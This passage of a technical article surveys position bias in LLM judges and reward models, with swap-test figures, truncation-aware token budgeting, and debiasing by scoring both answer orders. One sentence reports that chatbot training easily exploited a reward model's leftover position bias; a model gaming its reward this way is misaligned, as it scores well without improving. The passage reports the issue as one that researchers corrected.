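| Jev (typed decision) | 10% | 2% | +5 and +6 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed decision) | 8% | 0% | 0 and 0 |
| Clef (typed decision) | 14% | 0% | +7 and +9 |
| Tev1 (typed decision) | 24% | 0% | +19 and +17 |

Subtracting the share of verdicts that change on a repeat from the share that change on a swap gives the share that change because of order. That share is 1% to 6% for the 2026 chat models, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude Haiku 5.5 changes 15% of its verdicts on a swap, but most of those changes would have happened without one. Across all eight typed decision models, order changes 8% to 24% of verdicts. Perplexity Decider changes 8% of its verdicts but favors neither position overall.

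Counting only changed verdicts also understates the effect of order on a typed decision model. On roughly a fifth of the prompts, swapping the answers moved the median model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the winner. A developer who uses the probability as a score would still get a different score.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested more judges, 21 models from nine providers, on the 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the rate at which the first answer wins. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 8.3. The measure has no sign, so it does not show whether a judge favors the first or the second answer.

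Norman and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B changes 7.7% of its verdicts after a swap and has a bias of 5.7 points. But if a judge always names a winner and changes 7.7% of its verdicts, the first answer's win rate can be at most 3.9 points from 50%. The two figures come from separate test protocols, which may explain the mismatch. Ties may also explain it. If a tie counts as a comparison the first answer did not win, an unbiased judge that declares a tie in 10% of cases would appear to have a bias of 5 points. Ties could also hide a real bias toward the first answer.

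The rates of changed verdicts are easier to interpret. For the 16 judges with such results, the median was 9% on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models might do better in normal use. They also found that a judge can be consistent when retested and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of any judge, but its test-retest reliability was 0.992.

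Mikhailov and colleagues found large differences between judges on their 2,205 pairs of answers. Each judge gave verdicts on five criteria in one reply and could declare ties. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86.8%. Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31.1%, and chose the first answer in both orders in 45.7% of cases. The answers average between about 100 and 400 words, depending on the language and the model that wrote them, so both fit in even a small judge's input.

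The same judges were also more biased on some criteria than on others. Their average bias was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, on the scale from −1 to +1 where positive values favor the first answer. The averages were about +0.20 for English, Norwegian and Spanish, and below +0.10 for Hindi, Yoruba and French. The questions and the models that wrote the answers also differed between these language groups, so language itself may not explain the difference in bias.

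Some tasks still produce large order effects in recent models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the replies swapped places, and even the best judge had a rate of 24.4%. These rates include changes that would also have occurred if the judges had seen the replies again in the same order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measured repeats as well as swaps, using judges that compare edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% when it received the same input again.

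In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of answer order from the effects of prompt wording and repetition. In one comparison, each judge evaluated 50 items with six wordings, in both orders, four times each. The researchers then split the chance that two verdicts on the same item disagree into parts due to wording, order, the combination of the two, and repetition alone. Repetition accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for a Qwen model and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest part. Two judges with the same position consistency may therefore need different remedies.

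### Judges that favor answer B

Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge* is the clearest example of a judge that favors the second answer. GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way, but less strongly. The judges compared summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, and had to reply with only the letter A, B, or C (for a tie). A third judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was closer to even. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 68 pairs and whichever came first both times in 38.

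GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite bias in other tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that it mostly preferred the first answer, and in the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues it chose the first answer both times in 22.1% of cases and the second both times in 6.7%. The direction of ChatGPT's bias has also varied. In 2023 the GPT-3.5 version behind it strongly favored the second answer, but the version that Lukassen and colleagues tested strongly favored the first. The 2023 prompt put the scores before the explanation, and the later one put the explanation before the verdict. The difference in bias could come from the change in version, prompt or questions.

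The direction of position bias can therefore vary within a single model. A published figure for a model may show the opposite bias from the one a developer's own prompt produces, so the developer needs a baseline from the same judge with the same prompt to tell whether truncation has shifted the judge toward A.

Smaller leans toward B are common too. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the second answer in both orders in 6.1% of cases, and the first in 1.0%. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) repeated 500 comparisons per judge in reverse order, using a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A DeepSeek and a Qwen model leaned slightly toward B, while Nvidia's Nemotron leaned so strongly toward A that position mattered more than quality.

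### Order matters most when the answers are close

In 2024, Shi and colleagues studied what makes position bias larger or smaller. Cai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the bias depends on the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues found that the difference in quality between the answers has a large influence, but the difference in length does not.

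The 2023 experiments had already suggested this. When Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B instead of ChatGPT, GPT-4 chose Vicuna 92.5% of the time in either order, and swapping the answers changed only 5.0% of its verdicts.

Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in the typed decision models, using the model's own probability to measure how close a comparison was. They pooled most of their tests, which varied position and other irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. These changes reversed 30% of the verdicts a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

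Two answers that seem close to a weak judge may be easy for a stronger one to tell apart. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is not, but the mistake can be hard to find. Norman and colleagues found that the median rate of changed verdicts rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. The rate for GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to identify the correct answer, rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench.

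Position decides the verdict only when it affects the margin more than content does. Suppose a judge favors the scattering answer by 0.8 for its content, and favors whichever answer comes first by 0.6. The scattering answer then wins in both orders, by 1.4 when it comes first and by 0.2 when it comes second.

If truncation halves the content part to 0.4, whichever answer comes first wins, even though the judge's lean toward the first place is still 0.6. A judge that already favors A could therefore choose A more often on truncated pairs without penalizing B for its missing text, and a judge that already favors B could choose B more often. None of the studies above tested this, but it follows from their results if truncation makes the answers harder to tell apart. So a larger lean among truncated pairs does not by itself show that judges penalize missing text.

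*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two copies of the same plain answer, so that only position differed, and every verdict was a tie. Order effects appeared only when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. The paper concludes that these judges have no general position bias. However, a judge can easily recognize that two texts are identical and declare a tie. Two different answers of equal quality would be a harder and more realistic test.

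### Do people favor the first answer?

A judge's lean may come partly from the people whose preferences it learned, or it may go unnoticed because those people share it. The annotators who worked with Mikhailov and colleagues chose A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. About 14% of their judgments of overall quality were ties. On the scale used for the judges, these figures give a lean of +0.14 to +0.24, at least as large as the twelve judges' average of +0.14 over all criteria.

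The two numbers measure different things. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so differences in quality cancel out. One person labeled each pair in one order, and a second person reviewed the label. If the better answer was in place A more often, the annotators would have chosen A more often even without any bias. Showing the same pairs to other annotators in reverse order would show whether the annotators were biased.

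Until someone does this, the labels are an unreliable way to detect a judge's position bias. A judge that always chose A would agree with roughly 60% of the annotators' non-tied verdicts if it saw the answers in the same order as the annotators.

### Order effects with only one answer

Many prompted judges score one answer at a time by choosing from a rubric, a list of scores with a description of each. Xu and colleagues showed that the order of this list also matters. They tested six open-weight models on 2,816 items from four datasets, using five-point rubrics in ten orders. Each score appeared in each place twice, so a judge that ignored the order would pick the score in each place 20% of the time.

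On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often, at 27.8%, compared with 16.8% for the last. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was almost even, at 20.3% and 21.1%. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

This does not make separate scoring favor answer A. Both answers are scored with the same list in the same order, so swapping the answers changes neither score. The order of the list can still decide which answer wins. Changing the order changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of the prompts.

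Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias comes from the model, not the rubric's layout, because every model received the same prompts. But their results only show that models differ under one layout. A model's direction might change under another, and GPT-4o-mini's reversal in comparisons of two answers is a reason to think so.

### Place or label?

A judge that often picks answer A may favor the first position or the letter "A". An ordinary swap test cannot distinguish the two, because whichever answer comes first is labeled A. Researchers can separate them by also running each pair with the labels reversed, so that the first answer is labeled B and the second A.

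Let c be the content part of the margin for the scattering answer, p the advantage of the first place and l the advantage of the letter A. The four runs then give these margins in favor of whichever answer comes first:

| First answer | Label of the first answer | Margin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | A | c + p + l | 1.0 |
| Ocean | A | −c + p + l | 0.2 |
| Scattering | B | c + p − l | 0.6 |
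| Ocean | B | −c + p − l | −0.2 |

Averaging the two rows with the same label cancels the content part. The first two rows average 0.6, which is p + l, and the last two average 0.2, which is p − l. Half the sum of these averages gives p = 0.4, and half the difference gives l = 0.2. In this example, two thirds of the apparent preference for the first place is a preference for the place itself, and the rest is a preference for the letter. If the last two rows had averaged −0.6, the judge would have no preference for either place.

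The calculation assumes that the effects are additive. A list that begins with B is unusual and might confuse a judge, so the test is worth repeating with labels that have no natural order.

The available evidence suggests that the bias comes from the order of the answers rather than their labels. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models go along with users, varied the letters and the order of two options separately. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect, but coming first gave an option an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. The options were not long answers, so this evidence is only indirect.

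The rubric experiment supports the same conclusion. Each score appeared in all five places, so Gemma's preference for the last place cannot be a preference for a particular number. The 2023 judges gave numerical scores to two numbered assistants, so their strong order effects cannot come from favoring the letter A. In *BayesJudge*, however, the second summary always had the label B, so Claude Haiku 4.5's preference could be for the place, the letter or both.

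Software can also create a preference for A when the model has none. Three of the typed decision models always return A when both options have the same probability. Lukassen and colleagues counted these ties as no verdict. Tev1 produced 414 of them in 15,195 requests. A developer who reads only the returned letter would record each tie as a win for A, and truncation could produce more ties if it left a model undecided.

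### Attention, position encoding and training

Zhang and colleagues proposed causal attention and position encoding as causes of position bias. Causal attention does treat the two answers differently, but that doesn't predict which one should benefit, and some chat models that use it favor the first answer while others favor the second. Position bias can also occur without causal attention. The DeBERTa reward model that strongly favored the last option in *One Bias After Another* uses bidirectional attention.

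Position encoding lets a model treat the two places differently, but it does not explain why a model would come to prefer one of them. Testing its influence would require two models that differ only in their encoding.

The typed decision models provide some evidence that architecture alone does not cause position bias. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, so all three models probably share the same attention and position encoding. Yet moving an answer to second place lowers its win rate by 6 to 8 points with Qwen, makes no difference with Perplexity Decider, and raises it by 7 to 9 points with Clef. The differences must come from the later training, the form of the request, or the missing explanation. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell which, because all of these changed together between Qwen and the other two.

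Training alone can also change an order effect. In Kirin's small evaluator, the order offset grew and then nearly disappeared during training, while the architecture stayed the same.

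## How can long answers be compared without cutting one more than the other?

When two long answers must share a limited window, a developer can decide how many tokens each part of the input gets before joining the parts. Megagon Labs' *Unlocking the Potential of Transformers for Long-Form Text Matching* describes this approach for a related task, in which a classifier reads two long documents in one input and decides whether they match. The software calculates the allocation in advance so that neither document takes up the other's space.

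### Dividing the window

Let L be the limit, s the number of special tokens, and q the number of tokens in the labels and the final question, such as "Which answer is better?". The prompt has p tokens, and the two answers have a and b tokens.

1. Tokenize the prompt and both answers separately, with truncation off, and count the tokens.
2. Reserve room for the special tokens, the labels and the final question. This leaves R = L − s − q tokens. If p + a + b is no more than R, everything fits and nothing needs cutting.
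3. Otherwise shorten the prompt first, but only as far as necessary and never below a minimum f. The prompt keeps p′ = max(min(p, f), R − a − b) tokens.
4. Divide the remaining room, W = R − p′, into two equal caps of W/2 tokens, rounded down.
5. If one answer is shorter than its cap, give the unused room to the other.
6. Join the lists of tokens and record the original and remaining length of each part. Joining the texts and tokenizing them again can change the count.

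Steps 4 and 5 amount to one formula:

tokens of A left = min(a, max(⌊W/2⌋, W − b))

The formula for B is the same with a and b exchanged, so each answer keeps the same text whether it comes first or second. A swap test then changes only the order.

Which part of the prompt to cut depends on the task. In a long chat, the request is usually in the last message, so the oldest messages can be cut first. A document that the answers summarize is harder to shorten, because the model needs it to check them. When Zhang and colleagues had o3 label pairs of such answers, they told it to give extra weight to invented facts and to how fully each answer used the source. Cutting the source removes the evidence needed to judge both, so f should be high in such tasks, even if more of the answers must then be cut.

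### A worked example

Suppose the limit is 512 tokens, of which 4 are special tokens and 12 are for the final question. The prompt has 300 tokens, answer A has 150 and answer B has 420, and the developer has set a minimum of 100 tokens for the prompt.

The reserved tokens leave R = 496 for the prompt and two answers, which total 870. The answers alone exceed the available room, so the prompt shrinks to its minimum of 100. That leaves 396 tokens for the answers, or 198 each. A is only 150 tokens long, so its 48 unused tokens go to B, which keeps 246.

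| Method | Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right truncation | 300 | 150 (100%) | 58 (14%) | Lost |
| Equal caps, whole prompt | 300 | 98 (65%) | 98 (23%) | Kept |
| The procedure above | 100 | 150 (100%) | 246 (59%) | Kept |
| Equal shares, shortened prompt | 100 | 104 (69%) | 291 (69%) | Kept |

Most of the improvement comes from shortening the prompt. If the 420-token answer came first, right truncation would keep 208 of its tokens and none of the shorter answer. The other three methods would keep the same text in either order.

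### Equal counts and equal shares

The methods in the last two rows of the table are fair in different ways. Equal caps limit each answer to the same number of tokens, while equal shares remove the same fraction of each answer.

Suppose both answers contain one false statement per 150 tokens on average, so that A has one and B has 2.8. If the model sees 98 tokens of each, both excerpts contain about 0.65 false statements, and the answers look equally accurate. Showing the same fraction of each answer, with the same total of 196 tokens, would give the model about 51 tokens of A and 144 of B, containing 0.34 and 0.96 false statements. B would still appear to be 2.8 times as long and to have 2.8 times as many false statements.

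But equal shares cut answers that could have stayed whole. In the example, A loses its last 46 tokens with equal shares, and those might contain the result of a calculation. The procedure instead keeps A complete and cuts only B, which can distort the verdict in either direction. The judge can't see any mistakes in the missing 41% of B, which helps B. But a judge that penalizes unfinished answers, as all five of Soumik's judges did, would count the missing ending against B.

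Neither rule favors a position, since both depend on the answers' lengths, not their order. They can still favor shorter or longer answers. A developer training a model should use the same rule in training and testing. Equal truncation did not significantly improve accuracy in the Oslo team's trial, but a rule can remove a bias toward A without making the verdicts more accurate overall.

### How SteamSHP's developers did it

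SteamSHP's training loss did not converge on inputs over 512 tokens, so Stanford NLP aimed for 500, which left room for small changes to the layout. They cut the post as far as possible before cutting the responses. They advise users to do the same, and suggest splitting the input into sentences and including only those that fit, so that the text doesn't stop mid-sentence.

SteamSHP was trained on only 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples, partly because some were still too long after the post was shortened. Stanford NLP also dropped Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment was less than twice as preferred as the other, and used at most five pairs per post.

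The test of SteamSHP-Large used 18,621 of 20,753 examples and left out the 2,132 that could not be made to fit within 500 tokens. The model was right on 72.0% of the examples used. That figure covers only pairs whose responses are short enough to fit together. The excluded tenth has the longest responses, which may be harder or easier to judge.

If SteamSHP were right on half of the excluded pairs, its accuracy on the full test set would be 69.8%. It would be 64.6% if SteamSHP got them all wrong and 74.9% if it got them all right. A model with a longer window that scored 71% on all 20,753 examples could therefore be better or worse than SteamSHP. To compare them fairly, a developer would test both on the 18,621 shorter pairs, then separately report the longer-window model's accuracy on the rest.

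Excluding long pairs from a benchmark is reasonable if the number excluded is published. It is less useful in a working system, which still has to choose an answer for those pairs.

### PairRM's separate limits

PairRM, the successor to PairRanker, has a separate limit for each part of its input. LLM-Blender's documentation lists 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each of the two answers. These add up to exactly the total limit of 2,048, so the special tokens must count toward one of the three limits.

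Separate limits prevent a long answer A from pushing out answer B, but fixed limits can waste space. For example, a 25-token prompt and two 600-token answers total 1,225 tokens, well under the total limit of 2,048. If the software applies the limits as listed, each answer still loses 188 tokens while 1,199 tokens reserved for the prompt go unused. The procedure above would keep both answers whole.

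A reply in nefelibata-mu's thread *What's the difference between llm-blender/PairRM and llm-blender/pair-ranker?* explains that the two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in training data and length limits. Because the data and the limits both changed, a better score for PairRM would not show how much the longer limits help.

### Other ways to fit long answers

A developer can keep the start and end of each answer instead of only the start. In the example, B's 246 tokens could be its first 123 and its last 123, with the middle 174 removed. This requires no extra computation and shows the model how the answer ends. However, the model will miss any mistake in the middle, and the two pieces may not make sense side by side. A developer can add a short note, such as "middle removed to save space", so that a prompted judge doesn't blame the author for the gap. A trained classifier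 would need examples of such notes in its training data to learn what they mean. The method works better for a calculation that ends with its result than for a proof, which can fail at any step.

Summarizing both answers covers their full length but needs another model call for each one. The judge then compares the summaries instead of the answers themselves. A summary may silently correct a mistake or introduce one, and it removes differences in style and detail that people may care about.

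Selecting passages is safer because it preserves the wording. Tang and colleagues did this with long source documents, but not with the answers, when they made training data. They found the passages that mattered for the verdict, had a strong model judge the answers using only those passages, and then put the discarded passages back to create a long training example. Selecting from an answer is riskier because a passage that looks unimportant may contain an error.

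Scoring each answer separately leaves it most of the window. With three special tokens, no final question and a 100-token prompt, 409 tokens remain for the answer, enough for all of A and 97% of B. The software should use the same shortened prompt for both answers, even though A would fit with the full 300-token prompt. Otherwise the model would score the two answers against different versions of the question.

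Separate scoring takes two passes, but each is shorter. For a 100-token prompt and two 250-token answers, two inputs of 350 tokens need about a third fewer attention pairings than one of 600. The model can't compare the answers directly, but this lowered SteamSHP's accuracy by only 0.005. Stanford NLP measured that drop on pairs that fit within the input limit, so joint comparison had all the text. On longer pairs, separate scoring might do better than joint comparison because it keeps more of each answer.

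### Encoders with longer windows

BERT and DeBERTa are encoders, models that read a whole input in both directions. Newer encoders accept much longer inputs. Longformer, the 4,096-token model that the Oslo team tried, saves computation by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbors, while a few special tokens attend to the whole text. ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings and accepts about 8,000 tokens. Its developers trained it first on short inputs and then on longer ones.

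A longer input limit does not always improve the scores. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, trained several models to grade school essays and measured their agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeBERTa, which could take in at most 512 tokens, reached 0.790. ModernBERT also reached 0.790, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.792, and Longformer reached 0.798. Agreement between two human raters was 0.745.

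The test essays averaged 343 words, so many probably fit within 512 tokens, and an average over all essays would understate any benefit for the longest ones. Longformer's advantage over DeBERTa was 0.011 for tenth-graders, who wrote the longest essays, and 0.002 for sixth-graders. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, likewise found no particular advantage for Longformer in classifying long texts.

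Ormerod and Kehat argue that the main reason to use a longer window is to let the model assess the whole essay, rather than to raise its agreement with human scores. Their grading rubric covers how well an essay is organized, and a model cannot assess that from a truncated essay, however closely its scores match the human ones. Similarly, a model comparing two answers may pick the better one from their first halves, but it cannot assess conclusions that were cut off.

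Long-window encoders can also compare two answers in one input. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained ModernBERT to read an instruction and two answers, followed by a sentence with a blank for the better answer's number. The reserved tokens must include this blank.

Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, each with 400 million parameters. They averaged 86.4% on the original RewardBench, compared with 64.9% for an older DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant and 91.0% for a model with 70 billion parameters. A single ModernBERT trained on all three areas reached only 75.6%. The comparison favors Pan's models because they saw both answers together, while the official test scores each answer separately.

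### What developers use in 2026

The strongest reward models are now much larger than these encoders. Most are decoders, the causal-attention models behind chatbots, with a small added layer that returns a score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 1,865 prompts. In five of its six areas, a model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth tests whether a model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one when several are correct. The table combines their results with those EvalForge reported in August 2026.

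| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| EvalForge's DeBERTa, 184 million parameters | Encoder | 25.3% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, 435 million | Encoder | 32.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion | Decoder | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Decoder | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5% |

The prompted judges date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher. For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the better result from two methods: choosing among all four answers at once and rating each answer separately.

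The large gap between the two small encoders and the decoders does not measure the harm from truncation, because the decoders also have more parameters, newer base models and different training data. Malik and colleagues show how much the base model matters. They trained reward models on the same preferences from two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The version already trained to follow instructions scored 72.8%, and the other scored 64.9%. Pan's results suggest that a well-trained encoder could do better than the two in the table, but those results come from the easier benchmark.

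Small decoders also need training for the task. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) cites a 41% drop on RewardBench 2 for prompted judges with 8 billion parameters or fewer, yet the trained Skywork model with 3 billion does almost as well as Claude Opus 4. A trained decoder is usually the better choice for a developer who needs a general reward model and can afford to run it. A small encoder still makes sense for scoring many answers on data like its training data. EvalForge's encoder takes about 40 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor.

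*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* also proposes a method that avoids part of the length problem, because the instruction takes no room in the input. A language model reads only the answer and guesses the instruction that produced it. The score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. However, a relevant but false answer can score high. For example, "The sky reflects the ocean" would probably lead the model to guess "Why is the sky blue?"

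### When a longer window is not enough

A model's context window is often much longer than the inputs in its reward training. Tang and colleagues note that two of the judges they tested were built on models designed for long inputs but had never been trained to judge long ones. A judge has to find the relevant parts of the text, compare them with both answers and give a verdict in the required format. A judge trained on short pairs may not be able to do this when the relevant sentence is thousands of tokens away.

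A judge can produce an unusable verdict even when the whole input fits in its context window. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, the judge that failed almost completely at 128,000 tokens, has a window of 32,000, but its accuracy fell from 65.4% with 4,000 tokens of context to 55.0% with 8,000 and 27.4% with 16,000. The long part was the source material rather than the answers, so these figures do not show how the model would handle two very long answers.

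Extending the window further does not solve this. Tang and colleagues tried one method that rescales positions without retraining and another that trains the model on long texts. Both helped somewhat on long inputs but made the model significantly worse on the short pairs in RewardBench.

Their own training mixed short and long examples and then rewarded verdicts that matched the judge's explanations. Accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose to 54.8%, while the RewardBench score barely changed, from 84.4% to 84.3%. But accuracy at 32,000 tokens was only 48.2%, about the same as guessing. Another model, Qwen3-8B, lost 3.4 points on RewardBench after the same training. The procedure used nearly 4 billion tokens and up to 36 hours on eight data-center chips for each model, which is a lot of computing for a developer who only needs to compare a few long answers.

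The limit in step 2 should therefore be the longest input on which the model has been shown to work, even if its window is larger. EvalForge now stores the training length in the model's configuration file, after an audit found code that used a longer limit.

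## Does judging in both orders, or training against order effects, remove position bias?

Judging a pair in both orders cancels a preference for one position if that preference is equally strong in both runs. Training against order effects usually only weakens them. Either method can make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate, and neither restores text that was cut from every input.

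### Two ways to combine the orders

A developer who has run a judge in both orders can combine either the scores or the verdicts. To combine the scores, the developer takes half the difference between the two margins, which is the content part. Its sign gives the winner. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* subtracts probabilities instead of margins, which gives the same winner because a larger margin always means a larger probability.

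The alternative is an agreement rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and recording every other pair as a tie. In the sky example, whichever answer came first won, with margins of 1.0 and 0.2. Subtraction favors the scattering answer by 0.4, but under the agreement rule the pair is a tie.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared two ways of combining judgments from both orders, using Llama-3.1-8B. The first combined the final verdicts and counted opposite winners as a tie, which earned half credit. Its accuracy was 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. The second averaged the probabilities from both runs and then took the most likely verdict, which raised accuracy to 73.1% and 78.1%. The two methods give the same result when the runs agree, so the whole gain came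 from pairs on which they disagreed. The strength of each run's preference is therefore informative even when the verdict flips.

Naming a winner in such pairs also risks larger errors. On RewardBench, it raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner counts for more than a wrong tie. Keeping the combined result as a number avoided this, with an accuracy of 73.2% and an error of 0.207, but this works only if the judge's software returns probabilities. If it returns only a letter, the agreement rule is the simplest option.

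The number of ties this rule produces depends on the judge. *Ideation Arena* (2026) repeated 500 comparisons of research proposals with the two proposals swapped. Ten judges kept 70.6% to 92.5% of their verdicts on overall quality, while GPT-4o kept only 45.0%. The rule would turn the remaining verdicts into ties. In *BayesJudge*, it would turn 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pairs into ties and 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

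A judge can be accurate in one order and still produce many ties when both orders are used. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested judges on pairs of code translations. The most accurate methods were right in about 65% of pairs but gave the same result after a swap in fewer than 25%. So in at least 40% of pairs, a correct verdict changed when the answers were swapped.

### When each run shows only the first answer

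In the illustrative model, the judge sees only the first answer and chooses it if its quality exceeds a threshold t. If the two texts have qualities q(u) and q(v), the margins are q(u) − t in one order and q(v) − t in the other. The threshold cancels when we subtract one margin from the other, and half the difference is ½[q(u) − q(v)]. This result compares both answers, even though the judge saw only one of them in each run.

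| | Threshold 0 | Threshold −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one order | 75% | 63% |
| Pairs the agreement rule decides | 50% | 27% |
| Accuracy on those pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement rule, half credit for ties | 75% | 63% |
| Accuracy after subtracting scores | 100% | 100% |

The agreement rule removes the bias toward A because position alone no longer decides any pair. If the developer settles the ties with coin tosses, accuracy is no better than with one order, but the developer knows which verdicts to trust.

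Subtraction's perfect score is idealized, because this judge measures the quality of whatever it sees without error. Subtraction also amounts to scoring the answers separately, since each pass evaluates one answer and the developer compares the results. A real joint classifier may be bad at evaluating a single answer if its training always included two.

Right truncation usually leaves part of the second answer, in which case subtraction may not cancel the penalty for missing text. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens and the input consists of four special tokens, a 25-token prompt, and answers of 200 and 450 tokens. The input is 167 tokens too long, so whichever answer comes second loses 167 tokens, which is 37% of the long answer but 84% of the short one.

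If missing text counts against an answer with the strength δ = 2 used earlier, combining the two orders replaces a bias toward the first answer with a bias toward the longer one. Subtraction leaves half the difference between the two penalties, ½ × 2 × (0.84 − 0.37), or about 0.46 in favor of the long answer, which would win 61% of the time if the answers were equally good. Under the agreement rule, if there is no other order effect, the long answer wins in both orders when its content advantage exceeds 0.74, but the short one needs an advantage of 1.67.

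Shortening both answers by the same rule in each order prevents this, but some text may then be missing from both runs. Right truncation would have shown each of these two answers in full in one of the two runs.

### Text that neither run contains

Judging in both orders recovers an answer's missing text only if the whole answer fits in the input with the prompt when it comes first. With the same limit and prompt, there is room for 483 answer tokens. If the answers have 600 and 700 tokens, each run includes the first 483 tokens of one answer and none of the other. The last 117 and 217 tokens appear in neither run, so combining the results cannot reveal a mistake there.

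If the prompt alone fills the window, both runs receive the same input. The same position wins both times, so the agreement rule always gives a tie. Subtracting the scores gives zero, unless rounding errors differ between the runs, in which case the winner is arbitrary.

Both methods double the number of passes. A developer could skip some of the extra passes by running the second order only when the first verdict is close, since Lukassen and colleagues found that confident verdicts rarely flip. But a judge that penalizes missing text may be most confident when truncation has removed almost all of answer B, so this shortcut is safer for pairs that fit within the input limit.

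### What random order in training balances

Shuffling the two answers in each training pair keeps a model from scoring well by always choosing the first. If the training inputs are long enough to be truncated, shuffling also makes the better answer lose its ending about as often as the worse one.

None of this forces the score to change sign when the answers trade places. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the better answer. Suppose the scattering answer is better and the classifier returns the margins of 1.0 and 0.2, which have a content part of 0.4 and an order part of 0.6. The average loss over the two orders is 0.556. Removing the order part would lower it to 0.513, and the scattering answer would win both times. Raising only the content part, to 0.55, would lower the loss further, to 0.497, but whichever answer came first would still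 win. Training can therefore lower the loss without making the verdict consistent.

Jiang and colleagues expected shuffling to teach PairRanker consistency. Zhang and colleagues write that shuffling helps but leaves the output of such models "highly asymmetric". They give no figure, but other results support the claim. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* trained its preference models on randomly ordered answers and found that some position bias remained. When the researchers used these models to train chatbots, the training could easily exploit that bias, so they subtracted one order's score from the other's.

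To measure the effect of shuffling more directly, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 pairs to reason about two answers before naming the better one. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the original model changed 44.1% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Training on each pair in one random order lowered this to 36.7%. Training on every pair in both orders gave 36.8%, so including the second order brought no further improvement on this measure.

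Another model trained with random answer order did better. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomized the order of answers when collecting training rewards and reports stable results across orders. The model also writes a rubric for each comparison, which could account for some of that stability, so the effect of random order is hard to isolate. An older model in the same test, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on a set of instruction-following questions in one order and 46.2 points lower in the other. Its average was about 53%, so most of its apparent skill in the better order came from the position of the right answers.

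### Scores that flip by construction

A developer can build the change of sign into the model. If g is any joint classifier, the score

s(A, B) = g(A, B) − g(B, A)

always reverses when A and B trade places. This is the subtraction from before, but the developer can also train the model on the difference, so that training improves the quantity used for the verdict. It still takes two passes for each pair, and text that is missing from both inputs stays missing.

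The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues avoids reading the answers together. It reads the prompt with each answer in a separate pass and represents each answer by a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, and the score is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

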